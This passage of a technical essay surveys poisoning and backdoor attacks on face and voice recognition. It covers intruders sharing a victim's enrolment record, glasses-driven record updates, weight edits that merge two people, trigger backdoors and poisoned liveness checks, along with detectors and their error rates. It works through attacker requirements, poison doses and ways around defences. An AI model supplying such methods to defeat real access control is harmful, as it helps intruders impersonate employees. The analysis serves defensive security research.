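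Other defenders inspect the images. In *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to pick out poisoned images and then added noise to them. This held the attack success rate to at most 20 per cent and reduced accuracy by up to 2.4 per cent. Some of the same researchers later built TrueBiometric. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) report that it detects and corrects poisoned images with 100 per cent accuracy.

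TrueBiometric first sends each picture to five general-purpose AI models that can interpret images, including 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with a prompt to look for stickers, unnatural make-up, glasses that seem pasted in, odd noise and similar signs of editing. If at least three models report something, the picture counts as poisoned. Wahida and colleagues tested this on 100 images from each of three collections, two of them of faces. The vote caught all 37 poisoned images and wrongly flagged between 1.2 and 5.6 per cent of the clean ones. It did so even though some models did poorly individually, including one that missed all ten poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 sample.

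A genuine photograph of Boris contains nothing that the request describes. The models judge each picture without the name on the folder or the other pictures in it, so they cannot detect that he is not Anna. A request to compare two pictures from the same folder would at least address whether they show the same person, but Wahida and colleagues did not test one.

TrueBiometric's correction step is even less suited to false labels. It adjusts the pixels of a flagged picture until a classifier trained only on clean data gives the picture its true label. An operator with the clean classifier and true label that this requires could find a mislabelled photograph just by comparing the classifier's output with the name on the file. Wahida and colleagues assume that the attacker leaves the labels correct. If Boris's photograph were wrongly labelled "Anna", the same procedure would alter it until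 the clean classifier identified it as Anna.

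## Can two people share one enrolment record?

The attacks described so far corrupt what a classifier learns. At a door that compares embeddings, such as Anna's, enrolment does not change the model, but a photograph of Boris filed under her name can become part of her record. The door would then compare Boris with a record based partly on his own photograph, and it could accept both Anna and Boris.

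In published experiments on faces and voices, two people could usually share one enrolment record when half of its samples came from the intruder. Most of the experiments simulate someone signing up for an online account, and none involves entry through a door.

### What the average of two people accepts

A system that stores one embedding per person often gets it by averaging. *CBW* (2025), a study of speaker verification, gives the formula. If a person supplies *n* recordings, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and the network *f* turns each into an embedding, the record is

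*v* = (*f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)) / *n*

Averaging evens out the small differences between one person's samples. If the samples come from two people, the result lies somewhere between them.

Let *a* be Anna's embedding and *b* Boris's, both of length 1, and let *p* be the share of samples that come from Boris. If every sample of a person gave exactly the same embedding, the record would be

*r* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *p* *b*

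Suppose also that *a* and *b* are at right angles, so that their cosine similarity is 0. This is a reasonable assumption for two people who look nothing alike, because unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Pythagoras then gives the length of *r*, and Boris's similarity to the record is

cos(*b*, *r*) = *p* / √((1 − *p*)² + *p*²)

For Anna, the *p* on top becomes 1 − *p*. With a threshold of 0.4, the results are as follows.

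| Boris's share of the record | Boris's similarity | Anna's similarity | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.97 | Anna |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.92 | Anna |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.83 | Both |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | Both |

If Anna enrols with ten photographs, three of Boris's just miss the threshold and four clear it comfortably. These numbers illustrate how averaging works and do not predict any product's score.

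Real samples vary, which lowers everyone's score. Suppose a new photograph of either person has a similarity of 0.8 to that person's own clean average. If the variation is unrelated to the other person's face, all the similarities in the table shrink by the same factor. Boris would score 0.44 with a 40 per cent share of the record and 0.57 with half, so he would still get in. Anna's score would drop from 0.8 with a clean record to 0.57 with an evenly split one. She would normally get in too, but with a smaller margin for bad light.

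A strict threshold would stop the sharing. In the right-angle example, the squares of the two similarities always add up to 1, so Anna and Boris cannot both score above 0.71. At a threshold of 0.75, Boris could get in only if the record matched him so closely that it no longer admitted Anna, who would probably report the problem. At a threshold of 0.4, even six unrelated people with equal shares of the record would all pass, since each would score 1/√6, or about 0.41.

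Some systems keep every enrolment sample and compare the newcomer with the nearest one. Boris's share of the samples then hardly matters, because the system can match him to a single good photograph of him under Anna's name. The surveillance module from 2026 looks for the nearest embedding in its database. If it stores each photograph's embedding separately, one wrong file could be enough for it to identify Boris as Anna.

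### Two faces in one account

Cole, Newman and Lin (2021), in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*, tested what happens when an account contains two people's faces. In their scenario, the victim signs up at home for a web service with face login. An attacker who has broken into the victim's router replaces some of the photographs on their way to the server. The attacker doesn't need access to the server or knowledge of its model.

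The experiments used two public collections of photographs, one of 200 people mostly against a white background and the other of 158 celebrities in varied settings. Each account had ten enrolment photographs. FaceNet, a face network developed at Google, turned each photograph into 128 numbers, which a simple classifier used to match the photograph to an account.

The attack succeeded more often as the attacker replaced more photographs. When the attacker supplied five of the ten photographs, the system recognised both the attacker and the victim as the account holder more than 90 per cent of the time on both collections. The system sometimes recognised the attacker more easily than the victim.

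Choosing an attacker who looked like the victim, such as a brother, gave no significant advantage. The averaging example may explain why, at least for equal shares. If Boris's and Anna's embeddings had a similarity of 0.3 instead of 0, his score against a half-and-half record would rise from 0.71 to 0.81, but he would already have passed at 0.71. With a 20 per cent share, his score would rise from 0.24 to 0.50. A lookalike might therefore still help an attacker who can replace only one or two photographs.

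The result is weaker evidence about Anna's door than it appears. The classifier had to choose among roughly a hundred or more accounts, so chance cannot explain a success rate of 90 per cent. But the attacker's photographs only had to resemble the victim's account more than any other, and Cole and colleagues mention no minimum score. At a door, the photographs would also have to score above a threshold.

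The network itself also seems to have learned from the mixed photographs. Cole and colleagues started with a pre-trained FaceNet, but describe training it further on the new photographs. They suggest that the network then picked out features that the victim and the attacker shared. A fixed network could not do this, since it gives Anna's photograph the same embedding whatever else is in her file. So the experiment's results may reflect both the mixed record and the changed model.

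The researchers also tried the attack on a real product, the face login app BioID. A woman opened an account and enrolled her face, then a man enrolled his in the same account, and afterwards both could log in. At least one commercial system therefore accepted a man and a woman as the same user. However, the trial involved only one pair and one account, and the man enrolled openly in front of the camera instead of intercepting anything. It is also unclear from the trial whether BioID averaged the two faces or stored them separately.

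The victim has little reason to suspect anything, because her own login still works. Cole and colleagues considered having the service send the photographs back for her to confirm. But she might approve them without looking closely, and an attacker who controls the connection could remove his own pictures from the reply. Many services also delete the photographs and keep only the embeddings, so she has nothing to inspect later.

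At a workplace, the attacker may not need to intercept anything. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports from a user survey that people are rarely supervised when they enrol their faces. It describes a corrupt insider who enrols while wearing a mask, then sells access to someone who wears the same mask. If the record instead mixed both people's faces, the buyer would not need the mask.

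### Two voices in one account

Experiments on voices separate the effect of the enrolment record from that of the model. In *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, Li, Baird and Lin (2022) began by registering with two widely used voice assistants, which took four phrases for Amazon's Alexa and three for Apple's Siri. They point out that neither assistant can be retraining its network during registration, because the user would have to wait a very long time.

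They then built their own systems from two speaker recognition networks, Deep Speaker and one from the Visual Geometry Group (VGG) at Oxford. Each user had ten recordings, and the system stored their average embedding. In every attack, they replaced half the victim's enrolment recordings with the attacker's. The attack succeeded if the attacker could then log in to the victim's account with his own voice.

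In some tests they had also poisoned the network beforehand. They chose 5 or 10 per cent of the accounts in its training data and labelled the attacker's recordings as belonging to those people. They wanted the network to place the attacker's voice close to many others, so that it would work like a master key. The victims whose records they later mixed had played no part in the training.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. LibriSpeech contains recordings of people reading books aloud, and VoxCeleb contains recordings of celebrities with more background noise.

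| Network and speech collection | Clean network | 5% of training accounts poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech | 88.0% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Deep Speaker, VoxCeleb | 93.7% | 95.3% | Not reported |
| VGG, LibriSpeech | 88.5% | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| VGG, VoxCeleb | 99.7% | 99.5% | Not reported |

Sharing the record accounted for most of the attacker's success. With a clean network, the attacker already got in at least 88 per cent of the time. Poisoning the network raised that rate by at most 5.2 percentage points, and in one case lowered it by 9. For an attacker who can get into half of a record, reaching the developer's training data would hardly be worth the extra effort.

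Li and colleagues did not report how often the attacker could enter an account when the network was poisoned but the account's record was clean. Their results therefore don't show what changes to the model could achieve without a mixed record.

Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, consider these attacks unrealistic. They object that Li and colleagues assume access to the training process and ten enrolment recordings per user, whereas real systems usually take one to three. The first objection does not apply to the tests on clean networks. Having fewer recordings may even help the attacker, since each one counts for more. If he supplies one of three, he has a third of the record, and a similarity of 0.45 in the averaging example. If the system takes only one recording, however, he cannot share the record with the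 rightful user. He can only replace the recording, which locks that user out.

It is doubtful whether an attacker could replace any recordings at a guarded site, where a colleague may be watching the enrolment. The experiments begin with the recordings already replaced.

### Can software recognise a mixed record?

A system meant to tell people apart should detect when one account contains samples from two people. In the averaging example, comparing a photograph of Anna directly with one of Boris would give a similarity of 0. But real pictures of the same person can also differ a good deal, so a simple similarity limit may reject honest users.

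Cole and colleagues first tried simple distance measures. For each account, they calculated the largest and average distances between its embeddings, and the smallest distance to anyone else's embedding. On the photographs with plain backgrounds, a detector using these measures caught every attack by a randomly chosen person. It did less well on the celebrity photographs, where the backgrounds varied.

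Their full detector, DEFEAT, adds a neural network that examines two embeddings from the same account together. As Chameleon's *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Service* explains, the network estimates the probability that one belongs to the genuine user and the other to an attacker. A second stage combines these estimates with the distance measures and compares the account with known examples of clean and attacked accounts. (Chameleon is the computing service on which the researchers ran their experiments.)

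DEFEAT was more than 90 per cent accurate however many photographs the attacker had replaced, and more than 99 per cent accurate when he had replaced nearly half, the share at which the attack works best. DEFEAT wrongly flagged between 0 and 1.11 per cent of clean cases. At the highest of these rates, it would flag about two honest employees in Anna's office of 200, and someone could clear them just by looking at their photographs.

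Those figures may not carry over to a door with a fixed network. In training DEFEAT, Cole and colleagues labelled a pair of photographs "infected" if the victim's account also contained the attacker, even when both photographs showed only the victim. With a fixed network, such a pair would look the same before and after the attack, so there would be no difference to detect. DEFEAT may rely partly on traces that the mixed photographs left in the network.

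Guardian, a detector that Li and colleagues built for voices, also compares samples in pairs. It takes two embeddings of 512 numbers each from one account and arranges them in alternating rows of a 32-by-32 square. An image-processing network then checks neighbouring rows for differences. Guardian repeats this for ten random pairs and classifies the account by the known accounts whose results are most similar.

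| Test of Guardian | Attacked accounts caught | Honest accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech | 95.2% | 5.7% |
| Clean Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech | 98.1% | 3.1% |
| Poisoned Deep Speaker, VoxCeleb | 83.1% | 13.5% |

The clean network is closest to Anna's case because only the record has changed there. In an office of 200, Guardian would flag about six honest employees, a tolerable number to check once. False alarms would be a bigger problem for a web service. If one new account in 1,000 were under attack, Guardian would raise about 31 false alarms for every real one.

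Li and colleagues also tested a network similar to DEFEAT's, which caught 80.4 per cent of attacked accounts but wrongly flagged 37.0 per cent of honest ones. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because they gave that network one embedding at a time. A single genuine recording of Boris contains no sign that the other recordings in the account are Anna's. When they gave Guardian single embeddings too, it caught 35.0 per cent of attacks, down from 95.2 per cent. Most of Guardian's success therefore seems to come from comparing samples within the account.

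Guardian often misses attackers whose voices are very similar to the victim's. Li and colleagues set a similarity limit that 95 per cent of normal accounts would pass, then selected attackers who sounded enough like the victim to pass it too. Guardian caught only 27 per cent of them. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the other attackers the similarity limit alone would have stopped. That figure would show whether an operator needs a system as elaborate as Guardian.

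A detector for fake voices cannot replace Guardian either. Li and colleagues tried one called DeepSonar, which caught 93.9 per cent of the accounts that contained cloned speech but only 5 per cent of those that contained a real attacker's voice. Guardian had the opposite weakness, catching only 13.6 per cent of the accounts with cloned speech.

*Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that looks for mixed accounts and hidden sound triggers at the same time. It pairs the recordings systematically instead of at random, so that it examines every one, and then takes a majority vote. It caught 95 per cent of the mixed accounts on LibriSpeech and 94 per cent on VoxCeleb.

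Its alarms were less reliable than these figures suggest. Of the cases it classed as mixed, 24 per cent on LibriSpeech and 32 per cent on VoxCeleb were not mixed. The researchers mixed about one account in 20 in these tests. If attacks were rarer in practice, as they presumably would be, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

Li and colleagues' study of Guardian and the newer study by Mohammadi and colleagues both replaced half of the recordings in each attacked account. Mohammadi and colleagues criticise Guardian for assuming that an attacker has corrupted up to half of the data, and present their own figure of 5 per cent as more realistic. But their figure is the share of accounts under attack, and Li and colleagues also ran tests at that share. The newer study therefore does not show that anyone can detect a smaller share of replaced recordings in a single account. DEFEAT is the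 only one of the three detectors with published results for accounts in which the attacker replaced less than half of the samples.

### Records that change after enrolment

A clean enrolment record may still be corrupted later if the system updates it automatically, for example by adding new samples after a successful login. An attacker who can get a few samples accepted may be able to move the record towards his own face without access to the original enrolment.

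In an early case, *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018) attacked a system whose classifier learns from embeddings of users' faces. They added one adversarial image to the classifier's training data. In the most successful attacks, the system then made the wrong decision more than half the time. Garofalo's thesis behind that work, *Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system* (2018), reports a drop in accuracy of about 45 per cent from one added sample.

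That attack makes the system unreliable but does not admit a chosen person, so it would inconvenience Anna more than it would help Boris. It also requires access to the training data and an image designed to do as much damage as possible. An ordinary photograph of Boris would probably have a much smaller effect.

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes how an attacker could gain lasting access without being noticed. He has one photograph of the victim and can stand in front of the camera, but cannot edit the record directly. He wears glasses printed with a colour pattern that a computer has designed to make his embedding more like the victim's. The first pair must bring his embedding close enough for the system to accept him as the victim. The system then adds his picture to the record, which shifts the record slightly towards his own face, so the next pair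 can disguise him a little less. After enough repetitions, he gets in without glasses.

The simulation used 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, three face networks and ten enrolment photographs per victim. All the glasses were added to the photographs digitally. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's ordinary pictures. The table gives the range of success rates across the three networks, with failed attempts to add a sample included in the count.

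| How the system compares a new face with the record | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of all samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the nearest sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a boundary learned around the samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The first two rows differ as expected, because one new sample among eleven barely moves an average, while a system that looks for the nearest sample can use the new one straight away. Giving recent samples more weight also speeds up the attack. With averaging, it raised the success rate after three attempts to between 55 and 86 per cent.

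The victim would notice little, since the system rejected her only slightly more often than before. In earlier research, the updating system discarded old samples as new ones arrived, and the attack soon locked the victim out. Keeping the old samples is more convenient for Anna, but it leaves the attacker's samples in place longer.

Two conditions made the attack easier than it would be against most access control systems. Lovisotto and colleagues set each threshold at the point where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, which gave false match rates of 0.9 to 3 per cent. The typical rate for access control is 0.01 per cent, and a threshold that strict would probably reject many of the intermediate disguises. The attacker also knew which network the system used. When the attacker had to design the glasses using a different network, the success rate after ten attempts fell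 to between 5 and 30 per cent, mostly because the system never accepted the disguise.

The rules for updating a record also matter. Lovisotto and colleagues report that Apple's Face ID added a sample after a successful login if the image quality was good enough, or when the user entered the right passcode just after a rejection. Microsoft's Windows Hello asked for a PIN or password before any update. This requirement would stop an attacker who has only the glasses, but not if Anna has told the attacker her PIN.

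The detection method relies on the attacker having to keep pushing the record in one direction, whereas ordinary changes in a person's appearance usually point in more varied directions. It draws a line from the centre of the record to each new sample and measures the angle between one line and the next. If the angle is very small, the system treats the samples as poison and removes them.

In the simulation with averaged records, this check caught more than 99 per cent of attacks at the second added sample, when the system still accepted fewer than 6 per cent of the attacker's ordinary photographs. It also flagged between 5 and 8 per cent of legitimate updates. For people who had started wearing glasses or sunglasses, it flagged between 11 and 15 per cent, because glasses shift every picture in much the same way. Wrongly discarding an update usually does little harm, since Anna can still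 log in with her old record.

The method needs two new samples before it can measure an angle. This is soon enough for a system that averages samples, but if the system compares each visitor with the nearest stored sample, the attacker may already have got in after the first. The tests also used unbroken runs of the attacker's samples. If Anna came to work between his visits, her samples would fall between his, and a check that compares only consecutive updates might miss the pattern.

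## Can a face recognition model be altered so that it takes two people for one?

If a face recognition model gives Anna and Boris nearly the same embedding, the system will admit Boris on Anna's record, even if that record was made entirely from genuine photographs of her. A guard who watches every enrolment can keep Boris's photograph out of the record, but this does not prevent the error, because the record also depends on the model that computes it. Most operators buy or download that model.

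Researchers have made a face recognition model take two people for one by editing its weights. It is less certain that mislabelled training photographs would have the same effect, because nearly all published poisoning experiments on embedding models rely on triggers.

### Merged classes

Zehavi and colleagues call the fault "merged classes". An altered model classifies photographs of two chosen people as the same person with probability close to 1, while its decisions about everyone else stay almost as accurate as before. The fault works in both directions, so Anna could also pass as Boris, and neither has to wear anything unusual.

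The geometry resembles that of a shared enrolment record. Let *a* and *b* be the average embeddings of Anna and Boris, both of length 1. Each can be split into two parts:

*a* = (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

*b* = (*a* + *b*)/2 − (*a* − *b*)/2

Both people share the first part and differ only in the second. If the model is altered so that it removes differences along the direction *a* − *b*, the second part disappears and both people are mapped to the same point, (*a* + *b*)/2.

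An evenly mixed record lies at the same midpoint, but a new photograph of Boris still gives *b*. If his and Anna's vectors are at right angles, the photograph's similarity to the record is 0.71. In the altered model, his new photograph and Anna's clean record both land on the midpoint, so in the ideal case their similarity is 1. A threshold of 0.75 would therefore reject Boris against the mixed record but accept him as Anna in the altered model.

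Removing one direction hardly changes other people's embeddings, because a randomly chosen person's embedding of 512 numbers has, on average, only 1/512 of its squared length along any one direction.

The merger is imperfect because photographs of one person vary. The common part of two perpendicular embeddings has a length of only 0.71, so the variation between photographs has a larger effect. Zehavi and colleagues calculate that the squared distance between two photographs roughly doubles, so some pairs exceed the match limit. They reduce this spread with a second adjustment.

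### How well the merger worked

The researchers altered two versions of FaceNet, each trained on a different collection of photographs. They tested ordinary accuracy on LFW, a standard collection of faces, and on SLLFW, a harder variant in which the pairs of different people look alike. Each row of the table averages 100 attacks on randomly chosen pairs of people.

| Test collection | Training collection | Merged pairs accepted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
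|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | VGGFace2 | 94.82% | 99.35% | 99.30% |
| LFW | CASIA-WebFace | 89.73% | 98.30% | 98.33% |
| SLLFW | VGGFace2 | 77.48% | 94.85% | 94.66% |
| SLLFW | CASIA-WebFace | 67.52% | 92.75% | 92.74% |

The setting in the first row is the closest to an earlier weight-editing attack by Dumford and Scheirer, which succeeded only about 37 per cent of the time. LFW's standard test has 6,000 comparisons, so a loss of 0.05 percentage points is three extra errors, too few for a buyer who ran the test to notice anything wrong.

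The attack would work even if Anna and Boris looked very different. When the researchers merged the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the model matched their photographs 98.47 per cent of the time. Three other pairs who differed in sex, skin colour or age gave almost the same result. When the researchers merged all four pairs in a single model, its ordinary accuracy fell only to 98.98 per cent.

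The lower success rate on SLLFW is more relevant to access control at a door. Zehavi and colleagues attribute it to the stricter match limit that the lookalike pairs require. An access control system set to allow 1 false match in 10,000 would probably also need a stricter limit than the one used for LFW, so 94.82 per cent may overestimate the attack's success there.

The attacker in this study needs the model file and some photographs of the two people, but no training data and no knowledge of who will later enrol. The researchers imagine someone who downloads a public model, alters it and uploads it as an improved version. In a latent class attack, by contrast, the attacker corrupts the data and the developer's training creates the fault. The FaceNet experiments therefore show that an embedding model can contain such a fault and still perform normally, but they do not show whether false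 labels could create it.

### What would mislabelled faces do in training?

One way to train an embedding model is with triplet loss, which Google's researchers used for the original FaceNet. Each step takes three photographs: an anchor *A*, a positive *P* filed under the same name, and a negative *N* filed under a different one. If *f* turns a photograph into an embedding, the penalty is

max(0, |*f*(*A*) − *f*(*P*)|² − |*f*(*A*) − *f*(*N*)|² + *m*)

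where *m* is a margin such as 0.2. Training reduces the penalty until the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least that margin.

If the folder for Anna in the developer's collection also contains photographs of Boris, some triplets will have Anna as the anchor and Boris as the positive, and training will pull the two together. Only a triplet with one as the anchor and the other as the negative would push them apart, and no such triplet exists unless one of them also appears in the collection under another name.

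The pull could stop too early to help Boris, though. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. If the embeddings of Anna, Boris and a stranger are all at right angles to one another, both distances in the formula are 2 and the penalty is 0.2. If the stranger's embedding doesn't move, the penalty reaches zero once Boris's distance from Anna falls to 1.8, which is a cosine of only 0.1, well below a door threshold of 0.4. However, developers often choose negatives who resemble the anchor. With a negative whose cosine to Anna is 0.3, the pull continues until Boris's cosine to Anna reaches 0.4. The result would depend partly on how the developer selects the triplets.

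For many newer models, the developer instead trains a classifier on the people in the collection, with a rule that forces their embeddings well apart, and then discards the list of names. False labels should work much as they do in a closed-set classifier, by pulling Boris's embedding towards the direction assigned to Anna's folder.

Both arguments assume that Anna has a folder in the developer's collection, which is unlikely for an ordinary employee. The attacker would have to get photographs of both her and Boris into the collection under one name, or exploit someone already there who resembles her. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) takes the second approach with voices. It distinguishes the target, a training speaker whose label is on the poisoned recordings, from the victim, who enrols later. In its most focused version, the attack starts from the training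 speaker closest to the victim, but it still needs a trigger.

### What has poisoned training achieved?

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) report in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoor methods designed for closed-set classifiers transfer poorly to embedding models. They made a backdoor work by adding a penalty to the training, which an attacker who only supplies photographs could not do.

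Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a study of complete face recognition systems, made models take two people for one with poisoned data alone. They added a trigger to 5 per cent of the training images, relabelled those images as a single identity, and continued training five kinds of clean embedding model on the data. When tested on people who were not in the training data, the models matched two different people close to 100 per cent of the time if both carried the trigger. An insider could therefore enrol while wearing the trigger, and anyone else who wore it could later pass as the insider.

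That attack requires a tampered enrolment as well as a poisoned model. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to make a person with the trigger match people who had enrolled normally, but succeeded at most 15.2 per cent of the time. The highest rates came from models that had learned their ordinary task worst.

Geometry suggests why. If the embeddings of unrelated people were perpendicular, a single face could match at most six of them at a threshold of 0.4, the same limit as for a shared record. Real embeddings are not exactly perpendicular, but a face that opens every account would still need a very distorted model.

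The master key attack by Guo and colleagues avoided this limit because their system used extra layers, trained to decide whether two faces matched, instead of comparing embeddings by angle. The researchers trained only those layers and left the embedding network unchanged. Their attacker showed his own face with no added trigger, and the people he impersonated had not been in the training data. At the lowest dose of poison, he passed as 84 to 86 per cent of them when given three attempts. This is the closest published test to Boris walking up to the camera, but a door system that compares embeddings by angle has no such layers to corrupt.

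Boris needs to match only one person, so the six-person limit doesn't affect him. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) poisoned FaceNet's training so that one chosen impostor would match one chosen victim when wearing a digital pattern as a trigger. The attack succeeded 98.74 per cent of the time on average with a large pattern. With a small one, the success rate averaged 39.35 per cent and varied widely between models.

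The researchers attribute the weaker result to the model having to recognise the impostor as himself without the pattern and as the victim with it, although the two images were nearly identical. A latent class attack avoids this conflict because the model should always take Boris for Anna. It might therefore be easier to learn, but Unnervik and colleagues did not test an impostor without a trigger, and their victims were already in the training data.

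### How much poison would it take?

Le Roux and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned training images step by step for one model. The trigger still worked almost perfectly when 0.05 per cent of the images carried it, but at 0.01 per cent the success rate was between 0.4 and 4.2 per cent. In a collection of a million photographs, those shares would be 500 and 100 images. The researchers suggest that at the lower share, poisoned images came up so rarely in training that the model forgot the trigger in between.

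That limit may not protect Anna. Guo and colleagues' training collection had about 2.9 million photographs of 8,077 people, so an average person's folder made up 0.012 per cent of it. Developers routinely train models on folders of that size, and a model might also learn from one that contains photographs of two people. Boris's face would have no competing label, whereas a trigger has to override the faces on which it appears.

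For the same reason, a defence that works against triggers may miss the intruder. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a model learns a trigger faster than it learns real faces, so their defence removes the ten identities that the model learns most quickly early in training. This reliably eliminated the backdoor. The model would probably learn a folder of two dissimilar people more slowly than most, so that folder would stay in the collection. Their other recommendation, a cap on the number of images per identity, would at least limit the poison that one folder can hold.

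Tests with real objects were less successful than digital ones. The researchers trained a model to respond to a beige sticky note, and the attack worked every time in edited images. When ten volunteers held a real note in front of a camera, it succeeded in about 70 per cent of comparisons between pictures taken on the same day and about 20 per cent of those between pictures taken on different days. An intruder's face may vary less than a hand-held note, but an attack on a door would also have to work on a different day from the enrolment.

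The study's rates for complete systems are harder to interpret. In one system, 19.8 per cent of attacks with a small patch got past the face detector, the check for fake faces and the matcher. But the researchers also report that the check for fake faces rejected 96 per cent of untouched live faces, which would make the system unusable for access control.

### The "latent backdoor" is a different attack

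Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, used the term "latent backdoor" for a trigger that lies dormant in a supplied model. When the attacker releases the model, it has no class for the intended victim, but the attacker has already tied the trigger to the internal features that photographs of the victim produce. The trigger begins to work when a customer adds the victim as a class and retrains the last layers. "Latent" here describes the trigger, whereas in "latent class attack" it describes the undeclared class.

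In the face experiment, the attacker used 45 photographs of the victim and a square trigger covering 4 per cent of the image. The trigger made the customer's classifier misidentify other people as the victim every time. With only one photograph of the victim, the attack still succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time on average. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 91.8 per cent, compared with 97.4 per cent when the customer started from a clean model, but a customer without a clean version for comparison might not notice the drop.

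The study is relevant to Anna because it shows that a supplied model can carry a fault aimed at someone the customer adds later. It also suggests a partial remedy, since the attack's success rate dropped to zero when the customer retrained any layer before the one that held the trigger. But retraining that many layers takes more data than most customers have, and accuracy fell when the researchers did it with a small dataset.

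Merged classes sit in the model's last layer, which customers often retrain, and this might weaken the merger. An operator who only adds enrolment records does not retrain the model and would keep the fault.

### Can the operator check a supplied model?

Zehavi and colleagues suggest detecting merged classes by checking the rank of the model's last layer, which is the number of independent directions it uses. In a normally trained model with 512 outputs, the rank is almost certainly 512. Each merger reduces it by one, and anyone with the model file can calculate the rank.

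The same study describes a version of the attack that restores the full rank while keeping the two people merged. A merger learned from mislabelled photographs would probably also pass the check, because ordinary training would have produced the weights. The check can't be done at all if the supplier keeps the weights secret, as in a sealed reader or a cloud service.

Unnervik and colleagues compare two models from separate sources. They train a simple translation between their embeddings, using photographs of other people. For each new face, the system translates one model's embedding and checks whether it agrees with the other's. An attacker would have to plant the same fault in both models to avoid detection.

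A stricter check catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. When the researchers set it to flag 5 per cent of ordinary faces, it missed at most 12.78 per cent of the attacks. At 1 per cent, it missed 22.13 per cent on average and nearly half in the worst case. If 200 employees each entered Anna's office once a day, the 5 per cent setting would cause about ten false alarms a day and the 1 per cent setting about two.

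The check might do worse against merged classes. In the experiments, the trigger was meant to move the impostor's embedding all the way to the victim's, but a merger moves Boris's embedding only halfway to Anna's. It moves Anna's just as far, so the system would be about as likely to flag her as him. It would be simpler to enrol Anna separately in both models and open the door only if both recognise her. The clean model would then reject Boris, but either model could also reject an honest employee.

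### Poisoning the check for fake faces

Some systems use a separate model to distinguish a live face from a picture of one. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* describes how to make that model accept one chosen fake. The attacker hides features of the fake in photographs of live faces. These photographs keep their correct label and look almost unchanged.

On one collection of videos, the chosen fake passed as live every time against two detectors, but only when the poisoning rate was 50 or 60 per cent. On a second collection, it passed at most 40 per cent of the time against one detector and 43 per cent against the other, and the 43 per cent result took even more poison. Few attackers could replace so much of a developer's data. Le Roux and colleagues needed a poisoning rate of only 10 per cent to make fakes with a visible trigger pass as live at least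 99.9 per cent of the time.

Neither attack would help Boris, because he stands at the door in person and the check is not used to identify him. Poisoning the check would help an intruder who holds up a photograph of Anna. The recognition model would then match her face correctly, so the intruder would not need to merge her with anyone.

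## How could an enemy be classified as a friend?

Besides getting past access control, the latent class attack has a military use, which *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* mentions but does not test. A classifier could learn an unknown "foe" class as part of a "friend" class. The paper calls such a foe "zero-day", a term from computer security for a threat that defenders have not seen before.

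The radar systems described below are closer to the experiments than Anna's door is in one respect. They choose from a fixed list of vehicle types, just as the CIFAR-10 classifiers choose from a fixed list of objects, whereas most suppliers' doors compare a face with a stored record. However, an army can check a classifier's answer against other information, such as another sensor or the known positions of its own units.

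### A new vehicle under the wrong label

Suppose an army trains a classifier to sort vehicles filmed from a drone as friendly, civilian or hostile. Each class has 3,000 training images, 300 for each of ten vehicle types. The enemy has built a new armoured vehicle, and someone working for the enemy adds 300 images of it, labelled "friendly", to the training data.

The false images amount to 3.3 per cent of the clean data and one eleventh of the enlarged friendly class. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, false images made up half of the target class, so those results do not show that such a small share would be enough. But the friendly class already covers ten different vehicles, and the model has to learn each from 300 images. It would probably learn an eleventh vehicle about as well.

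The effect on a new picture of the vehicle might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Friendly share | Civilian share | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Poisoned | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The clean model has never seen the new vehicle, but it leans towards "hostile" because the vehicle looks somewhat like the enemy's older ones. If the vehicle is nearly identical to an older hostile type, the poisoned model has to give different labels to similar pictures, and it may start to call the older type friendly too. The army has test images of the older type and could notice the error.

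### What the attacker needs

The attack works only if the new vehicle is missing from the army's list of hostile types and from its test images. Otherwise correctly labelled pictures would counteract the false ones, and an ordinary test would show the error. But to poison the data, the attacker has to give the army 300 pictures of a vehicle it is not supposed to know about, and an analyst who looks at them may realise that the vehicle is new. The advantage may also be short-lived, because once the army has met the vehicle in battle, it can collect its own pictures, label them correctly and retrain.

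The false images must also reach the training data and resemble what the sensor will later see. Photographs taken from the ground would have little effect on a classifier that works on radar images from the air. Military training data is scarce, which may tempt developers to get it from outside sources. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, observes that labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are much scarcer than those of dogs. He adds that even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones.

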